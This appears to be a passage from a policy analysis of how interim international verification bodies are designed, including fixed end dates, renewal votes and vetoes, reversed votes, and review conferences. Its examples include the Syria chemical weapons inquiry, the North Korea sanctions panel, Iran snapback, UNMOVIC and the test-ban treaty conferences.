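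Koremenos tested the theory on a random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations. The full dataset has 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004 on economics, the environment, human rights and security. One group of researchers judged what problem each agreement addressed, and another recorded its provisions. This reduced the risk that someone who had seen an agreement's end date would read uncertainty into its background. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, Koremenos (2019) reports that uncertainty about future gains was high in 60 per cent of the agreements, and that more than half of all the agreements had a limited duration. She reports that statistical tests strongly support the link between this uncertainty and limited duration.

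The pattern also appears in comparisons between subjects. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2016) reports that more than 80 per cent of economic agreements have an end date, compared with just over half of environmental ones. An earlier working paper with the same title (Koremenos, 2009), which covers 145 of the agreements, found this kind of uncertainty in 80 per cent of economic agreements, 68 per cent of security agreements and 48 per cent of environmental ones. The security figure suggests that arms agreements are often candidates for a limited term.

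Her best example is the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which gave each exporting country a quota that also determined its votes. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. A limited term let both sides accept the first division, and governments kept cooperating through a series of fairly short agreements, revising the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 per cent in the first agreement to 30.8 per cent in the 1983 one.

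An end date may also help governments reach agreement sooner. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014), by David Bearce and colleagues, found that agreements with no limit on their duration took twice as long to negotiate as those with a limit and other short-term agreements. The end date may not be the cause, since easy subjects may produce agreements that are both quick to negotiate and short-term. Still, the finding matters for an interim body because it is of little use if governments take years to create it.

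Uncertainty is probably not the whole explanation. *Design in Context* (2014), by Copelovitch and Putnam, argues that theories of this kind overlook earlier agreements between the same partners, which should also affect the terms of a new one.

### Does the argument apply to bodies?

The typical agreement in Koremenos's sample does not create an intergovernmental body. When a food aid agreement expires, the parties can sign another with different quantities, but an expiring inspectorate may have laboratories, confidential files and several hundred employees. Her theory predicts that governments will use end dates less when replacement is costly. The high overall rate of limited duration therefore does not show that interim verification bodies should usually have end dates.

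Her sample also consists of agreements that have taken effect. A preparatory commission does most of its work before that point, and the sample would exclude any treaty whose commission is still waiting for it to take effect. The members of such a commission are usually unsure when enough states will ratify, not how the agreement will divide its benefits. Governments may learn a lot about cost and accuracy from running monitoring stations for five years and still not know when a rival's legislature will vote.

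INTELSAT fits the theory much better. Its founders disagreed about ownership and control, and they could learn from a few years of operation how much the satellites cost and who used them. They made the terms temporary, as Koremenos would predict, but did not make the satellites' operation depend on a date. They also required any permanent arrangements to safeguard members' existing investments.

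This suggests applying her argument more narrowly to verification. Where governments disagree about how to share costs, votes or access to data, they can put an end date on those terms and let the technical work continue. An end date on the whole body makes more sense where the body owns little and members could easily replace it, as with a small expert panel.

### What an approaching date costs

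The best-documented drawback of a fixed end date in arms control is a gap in inspections. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces, expired in 2009 before its successor was in force. Koremenos recounts in *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of her book, that the two countries could not monitor each other's arsenals for over a year. Both governments wanted a new treaty and eventually got one, so a fixed end date can interrupt verification even when no party wants to end it.

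Fixed end dates can also disrupt a budget. The UN funded the seabed authority until the end of 1997, and members began paying in 1998, the year provisional membership was due to end. The 11 provisional members accounted for one-third of that year's assessed contributions, according to the United Nations' *International Seabed Authority, in Two-Week Session, Makes Progress* (1998). Some members had not paid, and the authority did not know which of the 11 would still be contributing the next year. The 1994 agreement had fixed both the end of UN funding and the limit on provisional membership, apparently without any consideration of what would happen if they fell close together.

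Staff may leave for safer jobs as a closing date approaches, and the best inspectors probably have the most alternatives. None of the three interim arrangements provides evidence of this. The seabed authority's staff worked for a permanent organisation, an American company managed INTELSAT's satellites, and FAO and UNEP officials ran the chemicals procedure. An inspectorate with its own staff and a fixed end date would be at greater risk of losing staff.

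A fixed end date may also discourage a body from buying long-lived equipment, though this too is an inference. A body with two years left has little reason to buy an instrument that takes three years to install and should last for twenty. The seabed agreement had a similar mismatch. It provided for exploration contracts of 15 years, but a contract sponsored by a provisional member would end if that state lost its membership without ratifying. A mining company could reasonably have hesitated to rely on such a sponsor. Temporary terms need not discourage long-term spending, however. INTELSAT's members planned to spend $200 million under a temporary agreement that had no firm end date and protected their investment.

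A hard end date makes closure the default, so opponents can bring it about by waiting. In the seabed case, American opponents of the convention needed only to keep the Senate from consenting. Inaction was enough to end US membership, but the record does not show that anyone stalled with the date in mind. With a proposal date, supporters of the interim arrangement are the ones tempted to delay. INTELSAT's interim terms continued during the negotiations, so members who benefited from them could bargain slowly without losing those benefits. That may have contributed to the three-year delay, although the need for so many governments to agree would explain much of it anyway.

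## Renewal by vote

Drafters who cannot tell how long they will need an interim body often give it a short term and let its members extend it by vote. This is more flexible than a fixed end date, and it makes members regularly consider whether the body is worth keeping. It also allows opponents who can block renewal to close the body without persuading anyone else. Two UN Security Council investigative bodies ended this way, one for Syria in 2017 and one for North Korea in 2024, although a large majority of the Council's members wanted to keep both.

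### How a renewal works

The founding text fixes the first term. The Security Council usually gives its expert panels about a year, although it set no end date for the Iraq inspectors it created in 1999. Some weeks before the term ends, the penholder, the member that drafts texts on the subject, circulates a proposed extension. Other members suggest changes or ask for a technical rollover, which extends the mandate without altering it.

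A Security Council resolution passes if at least nine of the 15 members vote for it and none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it. A permanent member that dislikes a draft but does not want to block it can abstain.

After a failed renewal vote, the body continues until its term expires, and members can vote again before then. After the expiry date, they would have to create a new body, which also requires nine votes and no veto. The Syria inquiry had 24 days left after its first failed renewal vote and less than six hours after its last.

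The veto can make renewal risky even when no permanent member seems likely to object. Suppose each of the five permanent members is 98 per cent likely to let a renewal through, and each decides independently. The chance that all five do so is 0.98^5, or about 90 per cent. A body that needs renewal every year would then face about a one-in-ten risk of closure each year.

### The arithmetic of short terms

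Suppose every renewal vote has the same chance, p, of succeeding, and no vote affects the next. A body with one-year terms needs nine renewals to complete ten years, because the founding decision covers the first year. Its chance of lasting that long is p to the ninth power, which is 39 per cent when p is 0.9. A body with five-year terms needs only one renewal, so its chance is 90 per cent.

| Length of term | Renewals needed in ten years | Survival if p = 0.9 | Survival if p = 0.95 | Survival if p = 0.99 |
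|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 19 | 14% | 38% | 83% |
| One year | 9 | 39% | 63% | 91% |
| Two years | 4 | 66% | 81% | 96% |
| Five years | 1 | 90% | 95% | 99% |

With one-year terms, each renewal vote must have a nearly 99 per cent chance of passing to give the body a 90 per cent chance of completing the decade. Members might examine a five-year commitment more critically than a one-year one, so each vote may be less likely to pass when terms are longer. But the single five-year vote would have to fall below a 39 per cent chance of success before the longer term became the riskier choice. Members have less control with five-year terms, since a body that goes wrong in its first year will have four more years to run.

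Real votes are not independent, because the same governments return to the same question each year, and a government that agreed last time will probably agree again. Suppose half of all bodies are uncontroversial and have a 99 per cent chance of passing each vote, while the other half are divisive and have an 81 per cent chance. The average chance of passing a first vote is still 90 per cent, but 53 per cent of the bodies last ten years, compared with 39 per cent when every body has a 90 per cent chance at each vote. Most of the losses come from the divisive half, of which only 15 per cent survive.

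The other assumption, that a body's findings do not affect its renewal, is harder to defend for a verification body. Its job is to discover violations, and some of the violators will be Council members or their allies, so yearly votes would over time eliminate the bodies that do their job. Suppose each year brings a one-in-five chance of a finding that embarrasses a permanent member or its ally. If renewal succeeds 98 per cent of the time after a quiet year and 50 per cent of the time after such a finding, a body with yearly votes has about a 33 per cent chance of lasting ten years, compared with 83 per cent for a body that never makes such a finding.

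A five-year term also helps here, but less than the table suggests, because grievances accumulate. If members remember every awkward finding of the past five years when they vote, the chance of renewal in the same example falls to about 66 per cent, which is still twice the figure for yearly votes.

These numbers are invented, and two closures are too few to estimate the real numbers. The closures do show whether and how findings affected the votes.

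### The Syria inquiry

Inspectors from the OPCW, which enforces the ban on chemical weapons, had found that somebody was using chlorine as a weapon in Syria, but their mandate did not allow them to say who. The Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a joint UN-OPCW body, to identify those responsible. The founding resolution, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution 2235 (2015)* (2015), gave it one year and let the Council extend it "if it deems it necessary". Russia voted in favour, and its ambassador said the mechanism would help settle who had used the weapons.

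| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2015 | Create the mechanism for a year | 15 | 0 | 0 | Adopted |
| 31 October 2016 | Extend it to 18 November 2016 | 15 | 0 | 0 | Adopted |
| 17 November 2016 | Extend it for a year | 15 | 0 | 0 | Adopted |
| 24 October 2017 | Extend it for a year | 11 | 2 | 2 | Russian veto |
| 16 November 2017 | Extend it for a year (US draft) | 11 | 2 | 2 | Russian veto |
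| 16 November 2017 | Extend it for a year with changes (Russian-backed draft) | 4 | 7 | 4 | Too few votes |
| 17 November 2017 | Extend it for 30 days (Japanese draft) | 12 | 2 | 1 | Russian veto |

The 2016 renewals were unanimous, but members disagreed about the inquiry's scope. At the October vote, described in the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution 2314 (2016)* (2016), they could agree to extend the mandate by only a little over two weeks. Russia wanted the inquiry to cover the wider region so that it could pursue terrorist groups, while the United Kingdom and the United States wanted it to concentrate on Syria. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2319 (2016)* (2016) extended the mandate in full a day before the short extension expired.

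By then the delay had done harm. A year later, Uruguay's ambassador recalled that the mechanism had taken six months to work properly again and that many of its experienced staff had left. Six months was half of its one-year term. The British ambassador also said that staff had left and that the inquiry could not operate for some months. Both remarks appear in the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*. They are good evidence that an approaching expiry date drives staff away, even when all members say they want to keep the body.

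The October 2017 dispute was about timing. The mechanism was to report on 26 October on a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun, in which the Syrian government was the main suspect, and the United States wanted to settle the renewal before the report came out. Russia asked the Council to adjourn until 7 November. Its ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, argued that the Council should read and discuss the report before deciding on an extension. When the Council refused to adjourn by eight votes to four, with three abstentions, he vetoed the renewal and said that members could vote on it again after the discussion. Bolivia also voted against the renewal, and China and Kazakhstan abstained.

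Russia's request to see the report before voting on the mandate seemed reasonable, since members can hardly judge work they have not seen. But that order also lets an accused state's ally vote on the investigators just after they have accused that state. The British ambassador called the attempt to link the mandate to the report cynical. Supporters of the mechanism wanted a quick vote because the staff needed to know whether they would have jobs in a month. Nebenzia replied that sympathy for the staff was not the Council's business.

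The report attributed the sarin to the Syrian government and a mustard gas attack in another town to the Islamic State group, according to UN News' *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons*. Russia rejected the first finding. On 16 November it vetoed a US draft, with China and Egypt abstaining. The alternative Russia backed won only four votes, Sanders-Zakre reported in *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*.

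The following evening, hours before the mandate expired, Japan proposed a 30-day extension and asked the Secretary-General for ideas for reforming the mechanism. Nebenzia set out his objections most fully at that meeting, which is recorded in the UN Security Council's *The situation in the Middle East* (2017). He said no extension was possible until members had fixed the mechanism's fundamental shortcomings, and he called its work on Khan Shaykhun fictitious. He also argued that Japan was giving the Secretary-General an impossible task, because the reforms had to reflect the views of members who flatly disagreed. Earlier in the meeting, the American ambassador, Nikki Haley, had said Japan's reform clause was almost identical to one in Russia's own draft.

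Some of the criticism had wider support. Egypt, which voted for the Japanese draft, said investigators urgently needed to visit the sites of attacks and collect samples promptly. Ethiopia had warned in October that the Council could not overlook Russia's and Bolivia's concerns. A reform of the mechanism's methods might therefore have passed, and a review could have examined the objection that it had relied too little on visits. Since 30 more days would have allowed members to discuss better methods, it is difficult to see why a concern for them required closing the mechanism that evening.

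Nebenzia blamed the Western members for the closure because three permanent members had voted against the Russian-backed text. That text received only four of the nine votes it needed, so it would have failed even without their opposition. Each of Russia's three vetoes, however, blocked a text that would otherwise have passed.

By October 2016 the mechanism had blamed both the Syrian army and the Islamic State group for attacks, and Russia still voted for two extensions. By the time Russia closed the inquiry in late 2017, the mechanism had made a new finding, about a nerve agent attack. The United States had bombed a Syrian airbase in response to that attack, and Nebenzia brought up the bombing repeatedly. An awkward finding raises the chance of a veto, but how much depends on what else the governments are quarrelling about.

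### The North Korea panel

The Council imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006 and created a panel of experts in 2009 to report on how well states were complying. The panel had eight members and delivered 20 reports in 15 years, according to the International Crisis Group paper *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea* (Green, Gowan and Ungar, 2024). The Council unanimously renewed the panel's mandate every year for 14 years.

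A run of easy renewals is weak evidence about the next vote once a permanent member's interests have changed. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard method that adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials, would have put the panel's chance of another renewal at 15 out of 16, or 94 per cent. *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* (Davenport, 2024) reported that Russia had tried to narrow the panel's work in 2023. By the end of that year, Council members expected trouble.

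The war in Ukraine had changed Russia's interests. Russia was buying shells and missiles from North Korea in breach of the sanctions, and the panel had begun to report on this trade. At the meeting, South Korea's ambassador compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught. After the veto but before the mandate expired, three of the experts travelled to Ukraine and concluded that debris from a missile that had hit Kharkiv in January was North Korean, according to Security Council Report's *May 2024 Monthly Forecast* (2024).

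The United States circulated its first draft on 26 February 2024. Security Council Report's *Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024) describes three rounds of negotiation and five versions of the text. China asked for fewer reports and wanted the Council's sanctions committee to approve each one before the Council saw it. Russia proposed a sunset clause for the sanctions themselves, which would lapse unless the Council renewed them every year.

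The Americans made some concessions in their final draft, which kept the panel's midterm report confidential, reduced how often the committee reported and declared the Council ready to review by 30 April 2025 whether the sanctions were still appropriate. The draft did not include the sunset clause. On 28 March 2024, 13 members voted for the draft, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. The panel closed on 30 April 2024.

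Russia's ambassador gave his country's reasons before the vote. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*, he called the sanctions "detached from reality" and said they had burdened ordinary North Koreans without achieving their aims. He accused the panel of recycling newspaper headlines and judging poor-quality photographs, and complained that the sanctions had no end date and no provision for changing them.

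This last complaint deserves more attention than it got. The sanctions would continue until the Council voted to end them, but the panel needed a Council vote to stay in existence. The United States, Britain and France could each veto any change to the sanctions, and Russia and China could each close the panel by vetoing its renewal. Russia could not get the sanctions reviewed on their merits, so it used the panel's renewal date, the only time the others needed its consent.

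Russia's proposal would have given the sanctions and the panel monitoring them the same lifetime, so a single veto could have ended both. *Russia's Veto* (2024), from the Washington research institute CSIS, treats the demand as part of an effort to dismantle the sanctions altogether. Green and colleagues think Russia designed the proposal to fail, knowing that the United States could not accept it. It is hard to test whether the proposal was sincere, though China also supported an annual review, and in April Russia drafted a one-year extension of the panel tied to a decision on updating the sanctions. The draft found little support, and Russia paused the negotiations on the day the panel closed.

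Drafters could also give the monitor a mandate that lasts as long as the duties it monitors. The Council did not do this in 2009, when renewal must have looked like a formality. After April 2024, states still had to enforce the sanctions, but the Council had no independent experts to tell it whether they did.

### Where short renewals worked

Repeated renewals do not always favour the state that wants to close an arrangement. In November 2013, Iran and six powers (the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and Germany) agreed on the Joint Plan of Action, an interim deal to restrict Iran's nuclear programme while they negotiated a lasting one. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 per cent and gave IAEA inspectors daily access to its enrichment plants. In return, it received limited sanctions relief, including the release of some of its money frozen abroad.

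The Joint Plan of Action, the interim nuclear deal with Iran, was to run for six months from 20 January 2014, and the parties could renew it by mutual consent. They missed their first deadline for a final agreement and in July extended the deal to 24 November. They missed that deadline too and extended the deal to 30 June 2015. They then extended it three more times, by a few days each, before reaching a final agreement on 14 July. They kept the interim measures in place until the new ones took effect the following January.

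If each of those five extensions had been an independent vote with a 90 per cent chance of passing, the deal would have had only a 59 per cent chance of reaching July 2015. The parties' incentives made the real odds better. If the deal had lapsed, Iran would have lost the roughly $700 million a month it was receiving from its frozen funds, and the six powers would have lost the limits on enrichment and the daily inspections. Every party that could end the deal by refusing to renew it therefore stood to lose something, whereas Russia lost very little when the Syria inquiry closed and gained from the end of the North Korea panel.

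The IAEA's permanence helped, because a lapse would have ended some of its access in Iran without eliminating its staff's jobs or closing its laboratories. The short terms applied to each side's promises, much as INTELSAT's provisional terms applied to ownership and votes rather than to the satellites.

It is less certain whether the short terms brought about the final agreement. They put pressure on the negotiators, who still missed every deadline except the last. Critics could fairly say that the parties learned from easy extensions to ignore the deadlines. But the interim limits stayed in force throughout, and the inspectors kept their access despite the delays.

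The Security Council's 1540 Committee is an example of a body whose terms grew longer. It is named after a 2004 resolution that obliges every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. The Council first gave the committee two years, then extended it by two years in 2006, three in 2008 and ten in 2011. After two short extensions while members completed a delayed review, the Council extended it in November 2022 for another ten years, to 2032.

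By then the committee will have existed for more than 28 years on six renewals. With one-year terms it would have needed 28 renewals, and at p = 0.9 its chance of winning them all would have been about 5 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for six. Starting with a short term and lengthening it later is appealing for a new body because members can try it out before committing.

The committee probably won long terms because it threatens no state. It collects states' reports on their own laws and helps to arrange assistance, but does not investigate alleged violations. As with North Korea, the committee's mandate has an end date and the duties it oversees do not, but here no permanent member has had a reason to exploit the difference. An inspectorate that starts on a short trial term is in a weaker position because it has to win a longer term after it has begun to name violators.

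### Reversing the vote

Drafters can protect a body from a single veto by having the arrangement continue unless the Council votes to stop it. A permanent member can then use its veto only to block a decision to end the arrangement.

The International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals is the court that finishes the work of the war crimes tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia, including supervising sentences and protecting witnesses. In paragraph 17 of resolution 1966 (2010), the Security Council gave it four years from July 2012 and required a review of its progress every two years. After each review, the court continues for another two years "unless the Security Council decides otherwise".

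This differs from a plain open-ended mandate because the court has to account for its work on a fixed schedule. In its progress report, the court (IRMCT, 2026) noted that it had submitted a plan for the sixth review, in 2026, with timetables for finishing or transferring all of its functions.

If a body continues unless members vote to close it, closure depends on broad agreement that the work is done, which members may never reach. When the UN Security Council adopted the results of the fifth review in 2024, Russia abstained. Its representative told the Council that the court and the tribunals before it had been running for more than 30 years, which was hardly reasonable for a temporary body, and that the court's leaders expected some of its functions to last until 2052. Russia has long been hostile to the court, but the complaint is fair. The test-ban commission has reached the same age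 without any reviews.

Renewal by vote also creates a risk that a body will have to stop work if no decision is made in time, as the events of 2026 showed. In its *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), Security Council Report expected the Council to adopt a resolution on the court that month and noted that the chief prosecutor's term would end on 30 June. On 12 June, members debated how to close the court in an orderly way, according to allAfrica's *Security Council Weighs Future of UN War Crimes Mechanism As Closure Nears* (2026). At the end of the month, the Belgrade newspaper Politika warned in *Истиче мандат хашког Механизма* (2026) that the court might have to stop work entirely if the Council took no decision.

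Russia then claimed that the court had ceased to exist on 1 July. In August, nine Council members rejected this claim and maintained that the court was still operating under its statute and the Council's resolutions (Γαραντζιώτη, 2026, *Εννέα χώρες απορρίπτουν τον ρωσικό ισχυρισμό περί παύσης λειτουργίας του Μηχανισμού*, Cyprus News Agency). Russia could hardly have made the claim if the Council had clearly extended the court's mandate in June.

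The nine have the better reading of paragraph 17, which makes continuation the default. Russia might argue that a new two-year period begins only after a completed review. The Council had itself added to the confusion by adopting a resolution after earlier reviews. This made a reversed vote look like an ordinary renewal, and observers began to describe the mandate as about to expire.

Russia could not have closed the court by a vote. With nine members insisting that the court still existed, at most six could have voted to end it, and a resolution needs nine. Russia could only assert that the court had already ended. An ordinary renewal settles whether a body still exists by producing a dated resolution. Under a reversed vote, supporters have to rely on the wording of an old text and the absence of a later Council decision.

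Paragraph 17 also protects the court but not its prosecutor, whom the Council appoints. Reappointing the prosecutor takes an ordinary resolution, which a permanent member can veto. A body can therefore continue by default and still lose the person who runs it. The same rule should cover senior appointments, for instance by letting officials stay in post until the Council replaces them.

### Snapback

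The best-known reversed vote is in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the lasting deal that followed the Joint Plan of Action. The Council lifted its sanctions on Iran in resolution 2231 but included a way to restore them, which diplomats called snapback. Under paragraphs 11 and 12, any state in the agreement could notify the Council that it believed Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The old sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted.

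Under the usual procedure, the Western powers would have needed a resolution to reimpose sanctions on Iran, and Russia or China could have vetoed it. Under snapback, supporters of sanctions relief needed nine votes and no veto from the United States, Britain or France to keep the relief in place. A single accuser could start the process, and one permanent member could ensure that sanctions returned by vetoing continued relief.

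France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent their notification on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, with four members in favour, nine against and two abstaining. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September, Greenwich time. The reversed vote prevented Russia and China from blocking the sanctions' return, which they could have done under ordinary rules. It did not override a majority, since neither text came near the nine votes needed to pass.

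The snapback power was due to expire with the resolution on 18 October 2025, and the three European governments used it seven weeks earlier. The deadline may have prompted them to act, because after it passed they could no longer threaten to use the power.

Russia, China and Iran denied that the snapback was valid, partly because they thought the Europeans had not kept to the agreement themselves. The United States had tried to trigger the snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the agreement, but most Council members held that it had no right to do so because it was no longer a participant. A clause that takes effect without a vote needs to specify clearly who may trigger it, because the Council may never get the chance to rule on the question.

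The sanctions on Iran returned without a guarantee that anyone would monitor them. When the Council created an expert panel on Iran in 2010, it gave the panel a one-year term. On 17 September 2026, the United States asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate, according to *Russia, China veto US backed anti-Iran resolution at UN Security Council* (2026) by Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. Eleven members voted in favour and two abstained, but Russia and China vetoed the extension, according to *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (Massoud, 2026). The Western powers had written a rule that protected the sanctions from a veto, but had left the panel to an ordinary renewal vote, which failed as it had for North Korea.

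### What a reversed vote would have changed

If the Syria inquiry and the North Korea panel had operated under a rule like paragraph 17, Russia would have needed nine votes to close either one. No more than two members ever voted against extending the Syria inquiry on the terms its supporters proposed, and only Russia voted against extending the panel. Both bodies would almost certainly have continued, although Syria might have refused to cooperate and Russia would still have disputed their findings.

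Governments might not have created them on those terms. A permanent member gives up a good deal when it agrees to a body that it cannot later close, and the one-year term may have been what made the Syria inquiry acceptable to Russia, as Koremenos's argument about limited commitments would suggest. But Russia accepted snapback on 20 July 2015, less than three weeks before it voted for the Syria inquiry. The Iran agreement offered Russia something in exchange, since Iran would be free of sanctions in the meantime and the snapback power would expire after ten years.

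That bargain suggests how drafters might make a reversed vote easier to accept. They could let a body continue by default for two or three years at a time until a final date, after which it would need an ordinary renewal. A single objector could not then end the body in the middle of an investigation, and no member would have to accept it forever. The protection would weaken as the final date approached, because a single objector could block the ordinary renewal, but the body would face that risk at one vote instead of nine.

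## Review conferences and other review triggers

Members of a body that continues by default still need an occasion to ask whether it is worth continuing. Drafters use review triggers to create one without letting a single vote close the body. How well a trigger works depends largely on whether members must decide something when they meet or only discuss it.

The states that ratified the test-ban treaty have held 14 conferences about why it is not in force, but these have not obliged any government to ratify it. By contrast, when the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty met in 1995, they had to decide how long their treaty would last, and they did so in less than four weeks.

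### What a trigger needs

A review can be triggered by a date or an event. Nobody can dispute that a date has arrived, but it may come when there is little to decide. An event can be more relevant, provided outsiders can check that it has happened. Suitable events include the withdrawal of inspectors from a country, two years of costs above a stated sum or, in an agreement on AI, a measured level of capability. A裏 phrase such as "when circumstances permit" would not be suitable, because members would first have to agree on whether circumstances permitted a review.

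Someone must also have a duty to call the meeting. If members have to call it collectively, those who prefer the status quo can keep the item off the agenda. A named official, such as the UN Secretary-General, has less reason to delay.

Members need evidence for the review, so the text should specify who prepares it and what material the preparers may see. Otherwise, members may spend the review arguing about whose report to trust.

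Finally, the text needs a default outcome in case members disagree. Without one, a deadlocked review usually changes nothing, so a body with no end date continues to operate.

| Arrangement | Date or event | What members must decide | If they cannot agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq inspectors, 2003–2007 | None | Nothing specific | The inspectorate continues |
| Test-ban treaty conferences | From three years after the treaty opened for signature | How to speed up ratification | The Preparatory Commission continues |
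| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1995 | 25 years after entry into force | How long the treaty lasts | The treaty does not specify |
| Biological weapons support unit | Review conference, roughly every five years | Whether to renew the unit | The unit closes |
| New UN General Assembly mandates | Every three to five years (encouraged) | Depends on the clause | The mandate continues |

### The Iraq inspectors after the invasion

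The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) waited almost three years for Iraq to let it in. Its inspectors started work on 27 November 2002 and carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. They left in mid-March 2003, just before the American-led invasion, and never went back. They had found no evidence that Iraq had resumed its weapons programmes, but they had not resolved older questions, such as what had happened to the anthrax and nerve agent that Iraq had declared.

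The commission's mandate had no end date. The Security Council said in resolution 1483 of May 2003, and again in resolution 1546 of June 2004, that it intended to revisit the mandate, but it set no date for doing so. RFE/RL (2004) reported that the second resolution left the commission in "further operational limbo". The Council ended the mandate on 29 June 2007, more than four years after resolution 1483.

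The staff, about 50 experts in June 2004, kept working in New York. Trevor Findlay's *The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission*, published by the Arms Control Association, later put the headquarters staff at 60, with a small local staff in Baghdad and a list of 383 trained experts, 33 of whom were already on the staff. The staff studied satellite images and traced how Iraq had bought missile parts through front companies. In Jordan and the Netherlands, they found material from Iraqi weapons sites, many of which looters had stripped. By June 2007 the commission's entire presence in Iraq was two local employees who maintained the office equipment.

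Findlay put the annual budget at about $12 million, which matches the roughly $1 million a month that Security Council Report's *UNMOVIC* gives for 2006. Kulish (2007) put it at $10 million in *UN Weapons Inspection Team for Iraq, UNMOVIC*. At those rates, the commission spent between $43 million and $51 million from the inspectors' withdrawal to the end of its mandate.

The money came from Iraqi oil revenue that the UN held in a special account, and Iraq complained that it needed the funds for reconstruction. The Council members who had to decide the commission's future were not paying for it, so they had no yearly bill to remind them of it, as the test-ban commission's members do.

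#### Why members could not agree

The UN inspectors' task was to verify that Iraq had disarmed, so ending their mandate seemed to require a verdict on whether it had. The United States and Britain relied on the Iraq Survey Group, a team of 1,400 people they had set up with Australia to search the country after the invasion. Its final report, the Duelfer report, came out in September 2004. The United States saw no need for a separate UN report and refused to give the UN inspectors its intelligence data. Russia objected that the Council could not rely on a report from a country so involved in Iraq, and wanted the inspectors to reach their own conclusions.

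Members also disagreed about timing and about what to keep. Some did not want to give up international oversight before Iraq had a legitimate government that could offer guarantees. France and Russia wanted to preserve the commission's expertise in some permanent form, and the European Union was interested, but other permanent members resisted.

Some reasons for delay were less respectable. Security Council Report, which called the status quo the "path of least resistance", said that members were reluctant to reopen their quarrel over the war and that some may have worried the commission's files would show how their countries had helped Iraq obtain weapons material.

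The voting rules helped to keep the Iraq inspectorate open because its mandate continued by default. Russia could veto a closure it disliked, and the United States could block the final report that Russia wanted. The same veto power ended the Syria inquiry in 2017 because that mandate did not continue by default.

Iraq asked the Council to end the mandate in March 2005, November 2006 and April 2007. The commission's acting head, Demetrius Perricos, had also asked members to revisit it. He took the job in June 2003 expecting to stay six months, and was still there four years later. In March 2006 he told reporters that members increasingly agreed on the need "to wrap things up", but they took another 15 months to do so.

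#### How the mandate ended

The Council closed the commission by 14 votes to none, with Russia abstaining, at a meeting that lasted less than an hour and a half. The United Nations' *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors' Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1* (2007) reproduces the text of resolution 1762, in which the Council largely avoided a verdict on whether Iraq had disarmed. The Council recognised that the inspectors' work was no longer necessary to verify Iraq's compliance, but reaffirmed Iraq's duty to stay disarmed and invited the Iraqi government to report within a year on joining the relevant treaties. The American and British statement that all known weapons had been dealt with appeared in a letter attached to the resolution.

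Perricos told the Council that it had to judge whether to accept a "residue of uncertainty". He warned that intruders had broken into a former chemical weapons site and that insurgents had used chlorine in bombs. Russia's representative said he had abstained because the inspectors had never officially certified that the file could be closed. Security Council Report's *Update Report No. 10* dates the commission's formal closure to 29 February 2008, after staff had dealt with its archives and property.

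A dated review might have saved one of the four years and $10 million or more. Until September 2004 members could reasonably wait for the Iraq Survey Group to finish, and Iraq's first government under its new constitution took office only in the spring of 2006. But over the next year, the main remaining obstacles were disagreements that members had known about since 2004. If the founding resolution had required a decision within six months of any withdrawal of inspectors, and every year after that, members would at least have had to explain why they were waiting.

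A fixed end date could have been worse. If the mandate had expired a year after the withdrawal, the commission would have closed in March 2004, while the Iraq Survey Group was still searching and equipment was disappearing from the sites. The Council needed a duty to decide whether to continue the mandate, with a time-limited extension if it failed to decide.

### Fourteen conferences on the test-ban treaty

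The test-ban treaty, unlike the Iraq inspectors' mandate, has a regular, scheduled review. Article XIV provides for a conference if the treaty is still not in force three years after it opened for signature. The UN Secretary-General convenes it at the request of a majority of the states that have ratified, and the process can be repeated until the treaty takes effect. In practice, the conferences take place every two years. The first met in October 1999 and the fourteenth on 26 September 2025.

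The states that have ratified may decide by consensus on measures, consistent with international law, to speed up ratification. Signatories that have not ratified can attend as observers. The article does not let the conference change the list of 44 states that must ratify before the treaty can enter into force, and it has no provision for reviewing whether the Preparatory Commission should continue, shrink or work differently.

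Each conference mainly serves to issue a final declaration urging other states to join and to select two countries to coordinate lobbying until the next conference. Norway and Panama coordinated the lobbying after 2023, and the Philippines and Sweden then presided over the 2025 conference.

At the time of the first conference, 26 of the 44 required states had ratified. Ten more followed, the last being Indonesia in February 2012. The conferences may have helped, since governments were lobbying one another throughout, but nobody can say how many of the ten would have ratified anyway. No other required state has ratified since, despite seven more conferences, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. Papua New Guinea ratified between the 2023 and 2025 conferences, but it is not one of the 44, so its ratification did not bring entry into force closer.

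Part of the difficulty is that the governments taking the decisions have already done what the declaration asks, while the nine that could bring the treaty into force attend as observers or stay away. Reaching Critical Will reported that China, Egypt and Israel spoke at the 2025 conference. Egypt said it made no sense to press for the test-ban treaty without also getting every state into the Non-Proliferation Treaty and holding nuclear-armed states to their disarmament duties. El Salvador complained that delegates were addressing a practically empty room.

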